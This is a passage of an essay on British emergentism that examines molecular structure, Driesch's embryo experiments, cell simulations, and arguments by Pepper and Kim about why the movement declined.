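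Other critics think the approximation itself contradicts quantum mechanics. In 2015 the philosopher Hasok Chang, citing Olimpia Lombardi, argued that it gives the nuclei fixed positions and zero momentum. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle forbids this, since the spread in a particle's position multiplied by the spread in its momentum must be at least ħ/2. Lombardi later described quantum chemistry as combining classical mechanics for the nuclei with quantum mechanics for the electrons. Nancy Cartwright concluded in 2022 that chemists' approximations "violate the very theory that the chemistry is being reduced to".

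Huggett and colleagues answer that the fixed charges appear only in the first step, where they help to define a convenient set of functions, and do not describe the molecule. In the last step the nuclei have a wavefunction, and the uncertainty principle follows mathematically from that. Born and Oppenheimer's original expansion of 1927 began with stationary nuclei, but only as its first term. Huggett and colleagues compare that expansion with a calculation that starts from Newton's theory and adds relativistic corrections, which nobody would call purely Newtonian. Their reply is convincing, but it does not affect Hendry's argument, because he never claimed that the approximation violates the uncertainty principle.

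Woolley and Sutcliffe had a better technical objection. Combining the electrons' energies for all nuclear arrangements into a single operator produces a continuous range of energies instead of separate levels. One therefore cannot derive the molecule's separate energy levels by treating the motion of the nuclei as a small correction to that operator. Huggett and colleagues accept this, but their derivation uses a separate operator for each arrangement. They also mention Thierry Jecko's work showing how mathematicians make the method rigorous.

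Lombardi and three co-authors responded in 2025 with *What are we talking about when we discuss the Born-Oppenheimer approximation?* The title points to a real confusion, because Lombardi's colleagues had criticised what they called the clamped nuclei approximation, whereas Huggett and colleagues defend a procedure that goes on to give the nuclei a wavefunction. Both procedures exist. A chemist who stops after the second step and takes the lowest point of the surface as the molecule's energy does treat the nuclei as motionless, and so leaves out the vibrational energy that the remaining steps supply. After comments from Lombardi, Jecko and Woolley, Huggett and colleagues revised what they say about Woolley and Sutcliffe. They do not claim to have reduced chemistry to physics, and they think the approximation is far from sufficient for a full account of bonds, angles and handedness.

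### Mirror images and the measurement problem

Handedness is the hardest case. Some molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves. In 1848 Louis Pasteur sorted the crystals of a tartrate salt by hand into two such forms and showed that their solutions rotate polarised light in opposite directions. Corresponding nuclei are the same distance apart in both forms, so a list of distances cannot distinguish them.

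A model with two states shows how this case differs from ethanol and dimethyl ether. Suppose a molecule has two minima whose energies differ by D, and let t measure how easily the nuclei tunnel between them, that is, pass through the barrier without having enough energy to go over it. If t is much smaller than D, the lowest state is approximately

ψ = ψ_lower + (t/D) ψ_higher

so the probability of finding the higher structure is about (t/D)². For ethanol and dimethyl ether, D is about half an electronvolt and t is minute, because several atoms would have to change places. The lowest state is therefore ethanol almost entirely, and dimethyl ether is very nearly a separate state of higher energy. Scerri writes that the shared Hamiltonian gives both isomers precisely the same energy, but a Hamiltonian has many energy levels, and these two molecules occupy different ones.

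For mirror images, D is zero if only electrical forces act, and the lowest state is an equal superposition of left and right:

ψ = (ψ_L + ψ_R)/√2

Yet chemists always find such molecules to be either left-handed or right-handed. The German physicist Friedrich Hund noticed this paradox in 1927 and suggested that a left-handed molecule may take an extremely long time to become right-handed. In the two-state model, the time is h/4t, where h is Planck's constant. Ammonia, a pyramid-shaped molecule, turns inside out in about 20 trillionths of a second. For a sugar molecule, t is so small that nobody has ever seen one switch.

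Hund's answer explains why a left-handed molecule stays left-handed, but not how it became left-handed. Sometimes the explanation is biological. The physicist Philip Anderson observed that organisms make sugars of one hand only, while ordinary laboratory synthesis gives equal numbers of both. The weak nuclear force also creates a tiny difference in energy between the two hands. In the model this makes D slightly greater than zero, and if D exceeds t by enough, the lowest state is almost entirely of one hand. Franklin and Seifert object that an unequal superposition is still a superposition, which is true, although one of its parts may be negligible. The better objection is that the energy difference would not explain why laboratories produce both hands.

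Franklin and Seifert think that all these puzzles are cases of the measurement problem, the general question of how superpositions lead to definite results. They use a formulation by Tim Maudlin, who showed that three plausible claims cannot all be true:

1. A system's wavefunction specifies all its physical properties.
2. The wavefunction always changes according to a linear equation, such as Schrödinger's.
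3. Measurements have definite outcomes.

If a molecule is in a superposition of its left-handed and right-handed forms, the linear Schrödinger equation implies that the instrument measuring it will end up in a superposition of two readings, but chemists see only one reading.

The main proposed solutions have different implications for isolated molecules. On Everett's interpretation, each outcome occurs in a separate branch of the world, and an isolated molecule may have no definite structure until it interacts with something else. De Broglie-Bohm theory adds particles that always have definite positions, so the molecule can have a structure all along. Spontaneous collapse theories replace the linear equation with one in which superpositions of large systems end at random. Franklin and Seifert argue that philosophers must therefore choose among these theories to settle whether an isolated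 molecule has a shape. *Reframing the Reduction-Emergence Debate around Chemistry* considers what shape would be if isolated molecules lacked it. Perhaps a molecule has a shape only in relation to its surroundings, much as a person is polite only towards others, or perhaps it has a disposition to take on a shape.

Scerri, who had urged agnosticism about downward causation in 2012, proposed a similar explanation. He suggested that a newly formed C₂H₆O molecule is a superposition of ethanol and dimethyl ether, and that contact with its surroundings leaves only one of them within about a femtosecond, a millionth of a billionth of a second. Physicists call this process decoherence. In his 2024 commentary he argues that it makes emergence and downward causation redundant, and that the burden of proof lies with those who believe in them. Franklin and Seifert agree with him about the source of the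 problem but don't think decoherence solves it. Decoherence explains why the parts of a superposition stop interfering with each other, but if the linear equation always holds, both parts remain afterwards.

Some philosophers doubt that solving the measurement problem would be enough to explain molecular structure. In *Is the problem of molecular structure just the quantum measurement problem?*, Fortin and Lombardi (2021) call the claim too optimistic. Esser (2024), in *Relational quantum mechanics, causal composition, and molecular structure*, points out that interactions shape molecules and that physicists generally lack detailed models of how. Franklin and Seifert concede part of this. They try to explain only why the full Hamiltonian does not determine the observed structure, and they treat the justification for chemists' simplifications as a separate question. The derivation by Huggett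 and colleagues is more useful for that question than any interpretation of quantum mechanics.

Even if the measurement problem remains unsolved, it does little to support Hendry's position. It arises for the spin of a single electron as well as for a sugar molecule, so it is no evidence for powers specific to chemical structures.

### What a force of structure would change

The dispute over isomers and symmetry is about whether anyone could derive a molecule's shape from its particles and their pair interactions. That is a different question from whether configurational forces exist. If such a force gave atoms arranged as ethanol an additional energy W, the calculated energy surface would be wrong near the ethanol minimum. Hendry does not claim to have found such an error. He accepts that the electrical force is the only one that matters in molecules, and asks whether it determines everything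 that happens.

Hendry's other main example, the conductivity of water, is similar. In pure water at room temperature, about two molecules in a billion are split into charged parts at any moment, and the extra charge can pass along chains of molecules without any matter travelling the whole distance. No collection of intact, neutral water molecules has this power. Hendry asks why a power that appears only when molecules interact should count as already belonging to them. But the interactions are electrical, so even if we attribute the power to the liquid as a whole, we have no reason to add a force.

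Hendry could still say that structure decides the outcome where the laws leave several open. The laws do not leave outcomes open in this way in de Broglie-Bohm theory or on Everett's interpretation. They do in collapse theories, but each outcome has a probability that depends on the wavefunction. If being part of a certain kind of molecule also influenced the outcome, some results would occur more often in those molecules than the wavefunction implies. An experimenter could look for this difference by counting results, and finding it would be evidence for downward causation even if the Hamiltonian contained no new term.

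## Living things as wholes with laws of their own

Even if no molecule exerts a configurational force, an organism might. Around 1900, the most striking evidence that ordinary chemistry could not account for living things came from sea urchin embryos.

### Half an embryo that grows into a whole

The German biologist August Weismann had proposed that the nucleus of an egg contains a complicated structure that splits up as the egg divides, giving each cell the piece that determines what it will become. In 1888 Wilhelm Roux tested a similar idea by killing one of the first two cells of a frog embryo with a hot needle. The surviving cell grew into half an embryo.

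Three years later Driesch tried the same thing with sea urchins, as he recounts in *The Foundations of the Physiology of Development*. He shook embryos at the two-cell stage until the cells separated or one of them died. At first he got Roux's result. When a normal embryo would have had 16 cells, his had 8, with the right numbers of small, medium and large ones, arranged in half a ball. That evening the edges of the half-ball began to bend together, and by morning a small but complete hollow ball was swimming in the dish. Driesch still expected it to develop half a gut, but it became a whole larva, normal in everything but size.

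He then showed that one of the first four cells could also grow into a whole larva. He pressed embryos between glass plates, which flattened eight cells into a single sheet instead of two rings of four, and these embryos too grew into normal animals, although most of their nuclei had different neighbours than usual. He also fused two embryos into a single giant one. None of this fitted Weismann's theory. But other animals behaved differently. In comb jellies, which resemble jellyfish, a separated cell makes only part of an animal, and Driesch and the American embryologist T. H. Morgan produced the same defects by cutting away material at the side of the egg while leaving its nucleus intact.

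Driesch summed up the sea-urchin results in a formula for the fate of a cell X:

fate of X = f(s, l, E)

Here s is the size of the piece of embryo, l is the position of the cell within it, and E is whatever makes every piece develop in the proportions of its species. Driesch asked whether E could be a machine, by which he meant any arrangement of physical and chemical parts. Since any large enough piece makes a whole animal, each such piece would have to contain the complete machine. But the possible pieces overlap, so the same cell would have to be one part of the machine in one piece and a different part in another. He argued that no machine stays whole when someone removes or rearranges its parts at will. He concluded that E was not an arrangement of matter, and named it entelechy.

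### Broad's reply, and what cells do after the cut

Broad did not find this convincing even as an argument against mechanism. He pointed out that the smallest piece anyone can cut from an embryo may contain an enormous number of similar microscopic structures, each very complex, so cutting the embryo could leave many of them whole in every piece.

He was right about the copies, since each cell of the early embryo contains a full set of the animal's DNA. But identical copies do not explain how a cell makes the right part of the body. To find out, Suzuki, Yaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling the regulative development and molecular mechanisms of identical sea urchin twins*, repeated Driesch's experiment on a Japanese species. The half embryo becomes a flat sheet, which curls into a cup and then closes into a sphere. The closing step requires actin and myosin, the proteins that also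 contract muscles, and junctions that hold neighbouring cells together. More than 90 per cent of untreated half embryos formed spheres. When the researchers stopped actin from assembling, all the treated half embryos stopped at the cup stage.

Closing the cup brings the future front and rear of the animal next to each other, but about six hours later they are at opposite poles again. The rear stays where it was, and a signalling system that normal embryos also use makes the front form elsewhere. When Suzuki and colleagues blocked this system, the cells at the original front remained the front. In Driesch's terms, a cell's position affects its fate because cells signal to one another, and they can do so again after a cut.

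The egg is also less uniform than Driesch's argument requires. *The Maternal Maverick/GDF15-like TGF-β Ligand Panda Directs Dorsal-Ventral Axis Formation* (2015) identifies a substance from the mother whose uneven activity across the egg sets the back-to-belly axis. If an embryologist separates the top of an embryo from the bottom, instead of one side from the other, at least one half usually fails to become a whole larva.

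Broad began his objections to the entelechy itself by comparing vitalism with chemistry, where chemists normally explain a substance by a special component. They had inferred that some elements existed before isolating them, and a group of atoms such as CH₃ affects how a compound behaves although, as Broad put it, it cannot exist in isolation. But chemists had isolated many other elements, and they could pass a CH₃ group from one compound to another and see what changed. Nobody had isolated an entelechy or moved one from a living man into a corpse. A vitalist might reply that nobody could perceive an isolated entelechy, which Broad said might be true but was "certainly very unfortunate". He also doubted whether entelechies were in space, and if they were not, it is hard to see how one could combine with a body.

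Some people liked entelechies because organisms look designed, and they imagined a humble mind looking after each one. Broad objected that a mind able to build a body would have to know far more than any physiologist, so it would deserve to be called a god. Even if Driesch had refuted mechanism, his experiments would fit organisms with laws of their own just as well as organisms with entelechies.

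### The second-order compound

Broad called Driesch's view Substantial Vitalism and the alternative Emergent Vitalism. On the emergent view, living behaviour depends wholly on physical structure but follows laws found only in living wholes. Broad thought the physiologist J. S. Haldane held this view, but he was not sure.

Broad explained the idea through chemistry. Silver chloride is a first-order compound because it is made of elements, while a living body is a second-order compound because it is made of other compounds. Broad saw no obvious reason why chemists should not some day synthesise all the compounds in a living body. But if nobody can work out how silver chloride behaves by studying silver, chlorine and their other compounds, then perhaps nobody can work out how an organism behaves by studying its compounds in lifeless surroundings. Biologists would then have to study organisms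 themselves and accept what they found. The power to reproduce might be an ultimate characteristic of this kind.

This reasoning establishes only a possibility. Chemistry made it worth taking seriously, because it seemed to offer a case in which the behaviour of a whole could not be deduced from its parts. Once physicists could calculate bonds from electrical forces, the analogy with chemistry began to favour the mechanist, since laws learned from atoms also applied to molecules. An emergentist can accept this and still say that something new begins with the cell, but the evidence for that claim has to come from cells.

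Broad had one argument that did not depend on silver chloride. Mechanists compare organisms with machines, and every machine whose origin we know had a designer. Matter does not naturally tend to form watches. So a mechanist who thinks that life began from lifeless matter should, Broad said, also believe in a God who assembled the first organisms. An emergent vitalist can suppose instead that complexes of one order naturally tend to combine into complexes of the next. He therefore judged Emergent Vitalism "distinctly to be preferred", although he saw no strong argument either way about how a grown organism works.

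The argument leaves out natural selection, which explains how things can come to look designed once some of them copy themselves with occasional errors. Selection cannot explain the first thing that copied itself, but a mechanist need only suppose that a suitable arrangement formed once, somewhere, under ordinary chemical laws, not that matter tends towards machinery. The tendency Broad proposed for complexes to combine also explains little until someone says when it operates, which he left to scientists.

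### Food, heat and the causal closure of physics

Physiologists had already looked for something extra in animals by measuring their energy. In a respiration calorimeter, an animal lives in a sealed chamber while instruments record the heat it gives off and the gases it breathes. The investigator also burns samples of its food and waste to find out how much energy they contain. If energy is conserved, then

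energy in food − energy in waste = heat + work + change in stored energy

In the early 1890s the German physiologist Max Rubner did this with dogs. Over trials totalling about six weeks, the heat he measured agreed to within one per cent with what he had calculated from the food and tissue the dogs had used up. The American chemist Wilbur Atwater and his colleagues then built a chamber large enough for a man, who lived in it for days at a time and in some experiments pedalled a stationary bicycle. Averaged over many experiments, the measured and calculated energy differed by well under one per cent. A man at rest gave off roughly 2,300 kilocalories a day, and one per cent of that is the energy in about six grams of sugar.

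A vital agent that moved muscles with energy from nowhere would have upset this balance unless its contribution was very small. But few vitalists needed such an agent. Driesch held that an entelechy adds no energy and only holds back or releases processes that could have happened anyway. Broad had listed the conservation of energy among the properties that stay the same at every level, including in living bodies.

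Calorimeter experiments like Atwater's would not detect a configurational force that conserves energy. Suppose that certain arrangements in living cells have an extra energy like the W of the three-particle triangle. This energy is part of the stored energy, the last term of the equation. An adult whose weight is steady has about as many of these arrangements at the end of the week as at the beginning, so the change in W is close to zero, however large W is. This energy would show up only when many of the arrangements formed or broke up, as in rapid growth or at death, and neither happened to Atwater's men.

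The British philosopher David Papineau has used this history to explain why scientists came to accept the causal closure of physics. In a 2001 essay on the rise of physicalism, he argued that the conservation of energy is not enough to establish closure, since vital forces that followed strict laws could also conserve energy. He also pointed to the discovery that many apparently separate forces, such as friction, were effects of a few basic ones, and to physiological research in the first half of the twentieth century. Researchers studied cells and nerves in increasing detail during that period and found no movement that required a special force to explain it.

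Spurrett (1999), in *The Completeness of Physics*, likewise defends closure by appeal to the history of science, and complains that physicalists such as Kim rely on it without arguing for it. He counts as physical whatever one needs to fix the probabilities of ordinary physical effects, and hypothesises that one never needs anything chemical, biological or psychological. A biologist could refute this version of closure by finding a movement in a cell whose probability no physical fact accounts for.

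The weakness of the physiological argument is that failing to find a force is good evidence that none exists only if one would have noticed it. Physiologists in 1950 could not measure the force on a single molecule inside a living cell. They could, however, take molecules out of the cell and see whether the molecules still behaved as before.

### Taking the cell apart

Louis Pasteur had maintained that only living yeast can turn sugar into alcohol. In 1897 the German chemist Eduard Buchner ground yeast with sand, squeezed out the juice and added sugar, and the mixture fermented although it contained no living cells. The juice worked because of its enzymes, substances that speed up particular reactions. In 1926, the year after Broad's book appeared, James Sumner became the first to crystallise an enzyme, urease, and found that it was a protein. In 1969 two groups of chemists built an enzyme,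 ribonuclease, by linking amino acids in the laboratory, and it did the same job as the natural one.

These results bear directly on Emergent Vitalism because yeast juice in a flask is a lifeless whole. Enzymes often work at somewhat different rates in a flask than in a crowded cell, but ordinary differences in concentration and surroundings can explain this. Each time biochemists made a process run outside the cell, there was one fewer candidate for a law peculiar to life.

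Biologists also found that they could transfer a living characteristic from one organism to another by transferring DNA. Broad had said nobody could do this with an entelechy. In 1944 Oswald Avery and two colleagues turned harmless bacteria into a dangerous type by giving them purified DNA from that type, and the change was hereditary.

When James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA in 1953, they could also see how a cell might copy it. The molecule has two strands, each a long sequence made from four chemical units, A, T, G and C. An A on one strand always faces a T on the other, and a G always faces a C, because only these pairs have the right shape and arrangement of slightly charged atoms to fit together. If the strands separate, each determines the sequence of a new partner. Within a few years Arthur Kornberg was copying DNA in a test tube, using an enzyme from bacteria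 and a supply of the four units. The copying of hereditary material, at least, was therefore what Broad called a reducible characteristic.

Crick thought the matter was settled, and in *Of Molecules and Men* (1966) he told any remaining vitalists that what they believed today "only cranks will believe tomorrow". The ridicule suits belief in entelechies better than it suits Broad's view, which was compatible with DNA being a material structure. The evidence against Emergent Vitalism was strong for the processes that biochemists had recreated in glassware, but they had not recreated a whole cell growing and dividing, which is what Broad meant by reproduction.

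### A simulated bacterium

The nearest thing to a test of that is a computer model of a bacterium called JCVI-syn3A. Researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute in California made the bacterium by stripping the genome of a natural species down to little more than what the cell needs to grow and divide. The reduced genome has 493 genes, about a tenth as many as the common gut bacterium *E. coli*. Zaida Luthey-Schulten's group at the University of Illinois has modelled this cell in increasing detail.

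Thornburg, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental behaviors emerge from simulations of a living minimal cell*, simulated more than 7,000 reactions. They took the positions of 503 ribosomes, the structures that assemble proteins, from electron-microscope images of a real cell, and the amount of each protein from measurements on the bacteria. Most reaction rates came from experiments on related organisms, and the concentrations of small molecules were largely estimates scaled from *E. coli*. The researchers did not know the function of about a fifth of the cell's proteins.

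From this they calculated several things that they had not put in. On average 220 of the ribosomes were busy at once, which is within the range for slow-growing *E. coli*. The working copies of genes lasted about as long as the two-minute average in a related bacterium, and the cell doubled in roughly the right time. In 33 of 207 runs, however, the cell did not survive because it used up a compound that it needs for taking in sugar.

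The 2022 model could follow molecules through space for only the first 20 minutes of the cell's life. Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*, simulated the complete cycle, including division. Yates (2026), in *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides*, reports that the real cycle takes 105 minutes and that the simulated one came within two minutes of it on average. The model also predicts how unequally the two daughter cells share the mother cell's contents. But the group used images of living cells to constrain how the simulated cell grew, and Yates reports that they used experiments both to guide the simulations and to check them. The agreement is therefore less impressive than it would be if the experiments had come afterwards.

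Much can depend on a single such measurement. *Chromosome segregation in a minimal bacterial cell driven by SMC protein complexes* (2026), which builds on the model, has the cell copying its DNA at 100 base pairs a second in each direction, a rate taken from experiments on a living relative of the bacterium. At that rate, the cell copies its chromosome of about 543,000 base pairs in 45 minutes. The timetable drawn from the full simulation also allows 45 minutes for copying, from minute 5 to minute 50.

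Broad's archangel could fairly use some of this information. It can see microscopic structure, so it may know where the ribosomes are, just as an astronomer may know where the planets are. It may also use rates that chemists have measured on purified enzymes, because those measurements were made outside living cells. It could not fairly use a rate measured inside a living bacterium, because that rate, like a chemist's fitted formula, would already include the effect of any force peculiar to living cells.

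The simulation does test how the reactions combine. The group used rules for chemical reactions and diffusion that apply equally to lifeless mixtures, and the simulated cell grew and divided nearly on time. If living wholes had their own law of composition, these rules could well have given the wrong result. The evidence is moderate, because the researchers refined the model along the way, but it concerns the very power that Broad had proposed as a likely ultimate characteristic.

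A stricter test would start from the forces between molecules. *Molecular dynamics simulation of an entire cell* (Stevens, Grünewald and colleagues, 2023) shows how to build such a model of the same bacterium, treating small clusters of atoms as single beads. *Compartment‐guided assembly of large‐scale molecular models with Bentopy* (2026) describes a version with half the cell's diameter, about an eighth of its volume, that contains 7,193 proteins. The forces in these models are fitted largely to measurements on small molecules in water and oil, so if the simulated cell divided, that would be a genuine prediction. Simulating one cell cycle would take an enormous amount of computing, about 3 × 10¹⁷ steps at the usual 20 femtoseconds per step.

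### Strong emergence without a vital force

Some scientists defend strong emergence with arguments that no simulation of this kind would refute. Drossel (2019), in *Strong emergence in condensed matter physics*, calls a property strongly emergent if it has an irreducibly new aspect that the theory of the parts neither contains nor implies. Her main examples are solids and liquids. Physicists add assumptions when they derive the laws of electrical resistance or magnetism from quantum mechanics, often ones they would not have thought of without knowing the answer, yet textbooks present these laws as consequences of quantum mechanics alone. Like Scerri, Drossel points out that time has no direction in quantum mechanics. She argues that if the new properties affect how the whole behaves, they also affect how its parts behave, and that this is top-down causation.

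She describes living things as the most complex of the systems that depend on a constant supply of energy and matter. They also pick up cues about food and danger and change their surroundings, for instance by digging burrows. A description of an animal's molecules that left this out would not be enough to predict what the animal does.

Drossel is right about how scientists work, and the simulated bacterium is a good example, since nobody derived its reaction rates from Schrödinger's equation. But her argument applies to a copper wire as much as to a cell, so it doesn't show that living things follow laws that lifeless matter doesn't. She also infers an additional influence from the lack of a derivation, when the derivation may just be too hard to do. A mechanist can include the animal's surroundings in the calculation as more matter.

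The British physiologist Denis Noble offers a more specifically biological case. In 1960 he published a mathematical model of a heart cell's rhythm. Charged atoms flow through channels in the cell's outer membrane and change the voltage across it, and the voltage opens and closes the channels. If the experimenter holds the voltage constant, the rhythm stops, although every channel still works. Noble regards this as downward causation, because the voltage belongs to the cell and not to any one channel. Lloyd Morgan would have said that the voltage changes the "go of events". Yet the voltage opens a channel by pulling on charged parts of the channel protein, and that pull is the ordinary electrical force between particles.

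## Whether science or philosophy ended the movement

By the mid-1930s British emergentism had few active defenders. John Michael writes in *Emergence – still trendy after all these years* that it "fizzled out" in that decade and that a relatively silent period followed. Historians disagree about why. The reason for the decline does not settle whether philosophers were right to give up configurational forces, because the quantum explanation of the bond would be just as good even if no emergentist had ever changed his mind because of it.

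### McLaughlin's claim and his evidence

McLaughlin contends that advances in science brought down British emergentism, and he finds no "philosophical mistakes" in it. He thinks it is no coincidence that the movement's last major book appeared in 1925, just before the new quantum mechanics. Physicists then used quantum mechanics to explain chemical bonds, which helped biologists explain heredity, and the evidence for configurational forces gradually disappeared.

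*The philosophical complaint against emergence* accepts that the doctrine is coherent but doubts that Broad or McLaughlin has shown it to be a real possibility, rather than merely free of contradiction. The three-particle triangle partly answers this doubt, because once the extra energy W is written out, anyone can calculate how the particles in such a world would move.

McLaughlin has much less evidence for his history than for his verdict. He relies mainly on the dates, and he names nobody who abandoned emergentism because of quantum mechanics. He says in a note that he had essentially finished his chapter before he discovered that two philosophers, Ernest Nagel and Herbert Feigl, had already seen quantum mechanics as a serious challenge to emergentism.

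Hilbert and Sartenaer looked up both. In his 1952 article, Nagel mentions the specific heats of solids, the amounts of heat needed to warm them. Quantum theory explained these when the older theory of moving molecules could not. Nagel concluded that the thermal properties of a solid are sums of the properties of its parts relative to quantum theory, but not to the older theory. This is a good example of a new theory removing an apparent case of emergence. But it concerns heat, not bonds, and Nagel doesn't say there why anyone had stopped being an emergentist.

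They quote the phrase "risky and speculative guess", about explaining life by quantum theory, from Feigl's 1958 essay and conclude that he did not take the threat to emergentism very seriously. This is unfair to Feigl, because he was describing his own guess. He believed that once quantum theory could explain the chemistry of complex lifeless compounds, it would in principle explain organisms too, and he admitted that nobody had done this yet. McLaughlin is therefore right that Feigl saw the relevance of quantum mechanics, but a guess published in 1958 cannot explain why the movement faded more than twenty years earlier.

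### Quantum theory as an ally

In a preprint posted in March 2025, Hilbert and Sartenaer report that a long search turned up no text of the period that treats quantum mechanics as a serious problem for British emergentism, but plenty that treat it as support. At a philosophy congress at Harvard in September 1926, the American entomologist William Morton Wheeler listed quantum theory among the signs of an "increasing recognition of the fact of emergence". Jan Smuts, the South African statesman who coined the word "holism", told the British Association in a 1931 lecture that the quantum and life "both behave as wholes". He added that an electron inside an atom is no longer a distinct electron.

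According to Hilbert and Sartenaer, discontinuity attracted such people. Emergentists thought that nature advances in jumps, and physicists were now saying that energy also changes in jumps.

Wheeler made his remark a year before Heitler and London's calculation, so it can't show how anyone received that work. Smuts spoke four years after the calculation, but the wholeness he described is found in any atom and is close to what physicists now call entanglement, which adds no force. Neither man was defending chemical forces. Their speeches still count against the simple story that educated people around 1930 saw quantum mechanics as a victory for reductionism.

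Bohr matters more because McLaughlin relies on Bohr's explanation of the periodic table. In a lecture published in 1933, Bohr said that biologists must take the existence of life as "an elementary fact that cannot be explained", much as physicists take the quantum of action (Planck's constant) as given. He based this on complementarity, his idea that two descriptions of a thing can both be necessary even though no single experiment can display both. An electron, for example, behaves like a wave in some experiments and like a particle in others. Likewise, trying to follow every atom in an animal would kill it.

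Hilbert and Sartenaer are right that this means Bohr gives little support to reductionism. He gives little support to configurational forces either. In the same lecture he said that if biologists could extend their analysis to the atoms, he would scarcely expect them to find anything foreign to inorganic matter. His argument is about what an experimenter can find out, so it does not apply to Broad's archangel, who sees atoms without disturbing them.

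Some physicists went further than Bohr. Hilbert and Sartenaer report that Pascual Jordan, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, thought it supported the existence of non-material things such as souls or entelechies. McLaughlin himself passes on a story that Schrödinger, for a while after proposing wave mechanics, encouraged Driesch to keep developing vitalism.

Hilbert and Sartenaer go too far when they say that hardly any of the pioneers were outspoken reductionists. They do not discuss Dirac, who wrote in 1929 that the laws behind the whole of chemistry were completely known. Dirac did not mention emergentism, so he fits their claim about the texts, but he is a large exception to their picture of the physicists.

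### Pepper's dilemma

Hilbert and Sartenaer think that philosophers ended the movement, and they cite its critics. In 1924 a reviewer in *Mind* questioned the logic of Morgan's idea of emergence. Morgan's advice to "consider and bow the head" before emergents did not help his case. Others complained that on some definitions nearly everything is emergent, and that on others the only examples come from life and mind, which scientists understood least.

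The American philosopher Stephen Pepper made the most durable criticism in a short article of 1926. Goldstein, who wrote an introduction to a reprint of it, sets out the reasoning in detail. It runs roughly as follows:

1. At the lower level, some law connects the variables that describe matter, such as the positions and charges of particles.
2. Emergence would involve either a new relation among these variables or a relation among new variables.
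3. A new relation among the old variables is only a modification of the lower-level law.
4. New variables either depend on the old ones by some mathematical function or they do not.
5. If they do, one can express them in terms of the old variables, so they belong to the lower level as well.
6. If they do not, they make no difference to what happens there.
7. Whatever emerges is therefore either part of the lower level or an idle by-product.

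The extra energy W in the triangle depends only on the distances between the particles, so Pepper's third step applies to it. Pepper could say that the physicist had not finished writing down the law of motion. An emergentist can accept this, because it changes what we call the force without giving any reason to doubt that the force exists. Whichever level W belongs to, it would still be an energy that no pair of particles has and that no law for pairs implies.

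Paul Meehl and Wilfrid Sellars, in *The Concept of Emergence* (1956), objected to the fifth step. Suppose a doctor sets a child's dose by weight and estimates weight from age. The doctor can combine the two formulas into one that gives the dose from age alone, but the child still has a weight, and it is still the reason for the dose. Similarly, we may be able to remove an emergent variable from an equation even though it stands for something real and distinct from anything at the lower level.

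Meehl and Sellars also distinguished two senses of "physical". Something is physical in the wide sense if it belongs in the network of space and time, and in the narrow sense if one can define it using only the terms needed to describe the actual states of the universe before life appeared. An emergent sensation could be physical in the wide sense but not the narrow one. They concluded that whether any such things exist is an empirical question, and that Pepper's "formal" proof that none can exist is invalid.

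Goldstein objects instead that Pepper assumed from the start that nothing really new can come into being. He points out that physicists regularly introduce new variables for wholes. The magnetisation of a piece of iron, for instance, measures how closely the spins of its atoms align. Such variables are useful, but they don't refute Pepper, who would count the magnetisation as part of the lower level because one can calculate it from the individual spins.

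### Kim's exclusion argument

Hilbert and Sartenaer see Pepper as a forerunner of Kim, who used a similar dilemma in 1989 against non-reductive materialism, the view that mental properties depend on physical ones without being identical to them. In 1992 he turned it against emergentism. Applied to an emergent property M of an organism, whose physical basis is P, the argument goes like this:

1. M depends on P, so that whenever P occurs, M does too.
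2. M is not identical to P or to any other physical property.
3. M causes some physical effect E, such as the movement of an arm.
4. Every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause (the causal closure of physics). In this case it is P.
5. An effect does not have two separate sufficient causes, except in unusual cases such as a man whom two assassins shoot at the same moment.
6. E is not such a case.
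7. So P causes E, and M does not. This contradicts the third premise.

Keeping M's influence requires giving up one of the other premises. Identifying M with P leads to reductive materialism, and giving up closure seems to lead back towards dualism. Kim objects to attempts to avoid both, saying that one cannot "have the cake and eat it too".

But British emergentists who believed in configurational forces never accepted closure in the sense this argument requires. In a passage quoted in *horgan on british emergentists* (2017), the philosopher Terence Horgan says they denied that physics is causally complete.

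In the triangle, the laws for pairs do not account for the whole acceleration, so closure fails if only those laws count as physical. If "physical" also includes W, closure holds, but the argument cannot exclude W because W is then a physical cause. Either way, we have to measure the acceleration to find out whether there is an additional force.

Watson, in a thesis defending emergentism, finds an ambiguity in Kim's use of "sufficient". Watson argues that downward causation does not make every effect overdetermined, as a man's death is when two assassins kill him. A physical cause P can be sufficient for an effect E because P brings an emergent property M with it and M makes a difference to E. In that case, P would not have been sufficient without the law connecting it with M.

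Kim's argument is much more effective against people who accept closure and still want higher-level properties to have causal powers of their own, as many philosophers of mind did in the 1970s and 1980s. Sartenaer says in *Sixteen Years Later* that Kim's definition, which combines dependence on a base with irreducibility to it, is too narrow for the variety of emergentist views. Hilbert and Sartenaer (2026) add in *Once Upon a Time in Emergentism* that early emergentism, Morgan's in particular, was mostly a different view from the one now discussed under that name, because it treated time as productive. This makes Kim's argument a less reliable guide to what was wrong with emergentism in the 1920s.

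Kim's argument shows what follows if closure is true, but it provides no independent evidence for closure. The support for closure comes from the success of physics and physiology in explaining movements, so someone who rejects configurational forces because of Kim's argument is relying on that success.

### What logical empiricism can explain

Hilbert and Sartenaer attribute the end of British emergentism mainly to logical empiricism, a school that began in Vienna and Berlin in the 1920s. Its members thought that a meaningful statement must be either a matter of logic or testable by experience, and many of them hoped to unite the sciences in a single system. Emergentism conflicted with both ideas because it spoke of brute facts that one must accept with natural piety and divided science into levels with laws of their own. Hilbert and Sartenaer also point out that interest in emergence revived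 in the 1960s and 1970s, just as logical empiricism declined, though quantum mechanics had not become any more favorable to it.

This explains the long silence better than it explains the original decline. Goldstein says the movement had died out by the mid-1930s. For the logical empiricists' hope of unifying science, Hilbert and Sartenaer cite Nagel (1935), Carnap (1938), Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), and Oppenheim and Putnam (1958), all of which appeared well after Pepper wrote.

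The logical empiricists' case was also partly scientific. In 1958 Paul Oppenheim and Hilary Putnam proposed, as a working hypothesis, that each level of science could be reduced to the one beneath, from social groups down to elementary particles, and they defended this partly by citing past successes. Mark Bedau and Paul Humphreys, introducing their anthology *Emergence* (2008), say that interest waned in mid-century partly because people believed physicists had reduced large parts of chemistry and molecular biologists might do the same for life. Hilbert and Sartenaer list this anthology among the few works that dissent from McLaughlin's history, but on this point its editors are closer to McLaughlin than to Hilbert and Sartenaer.

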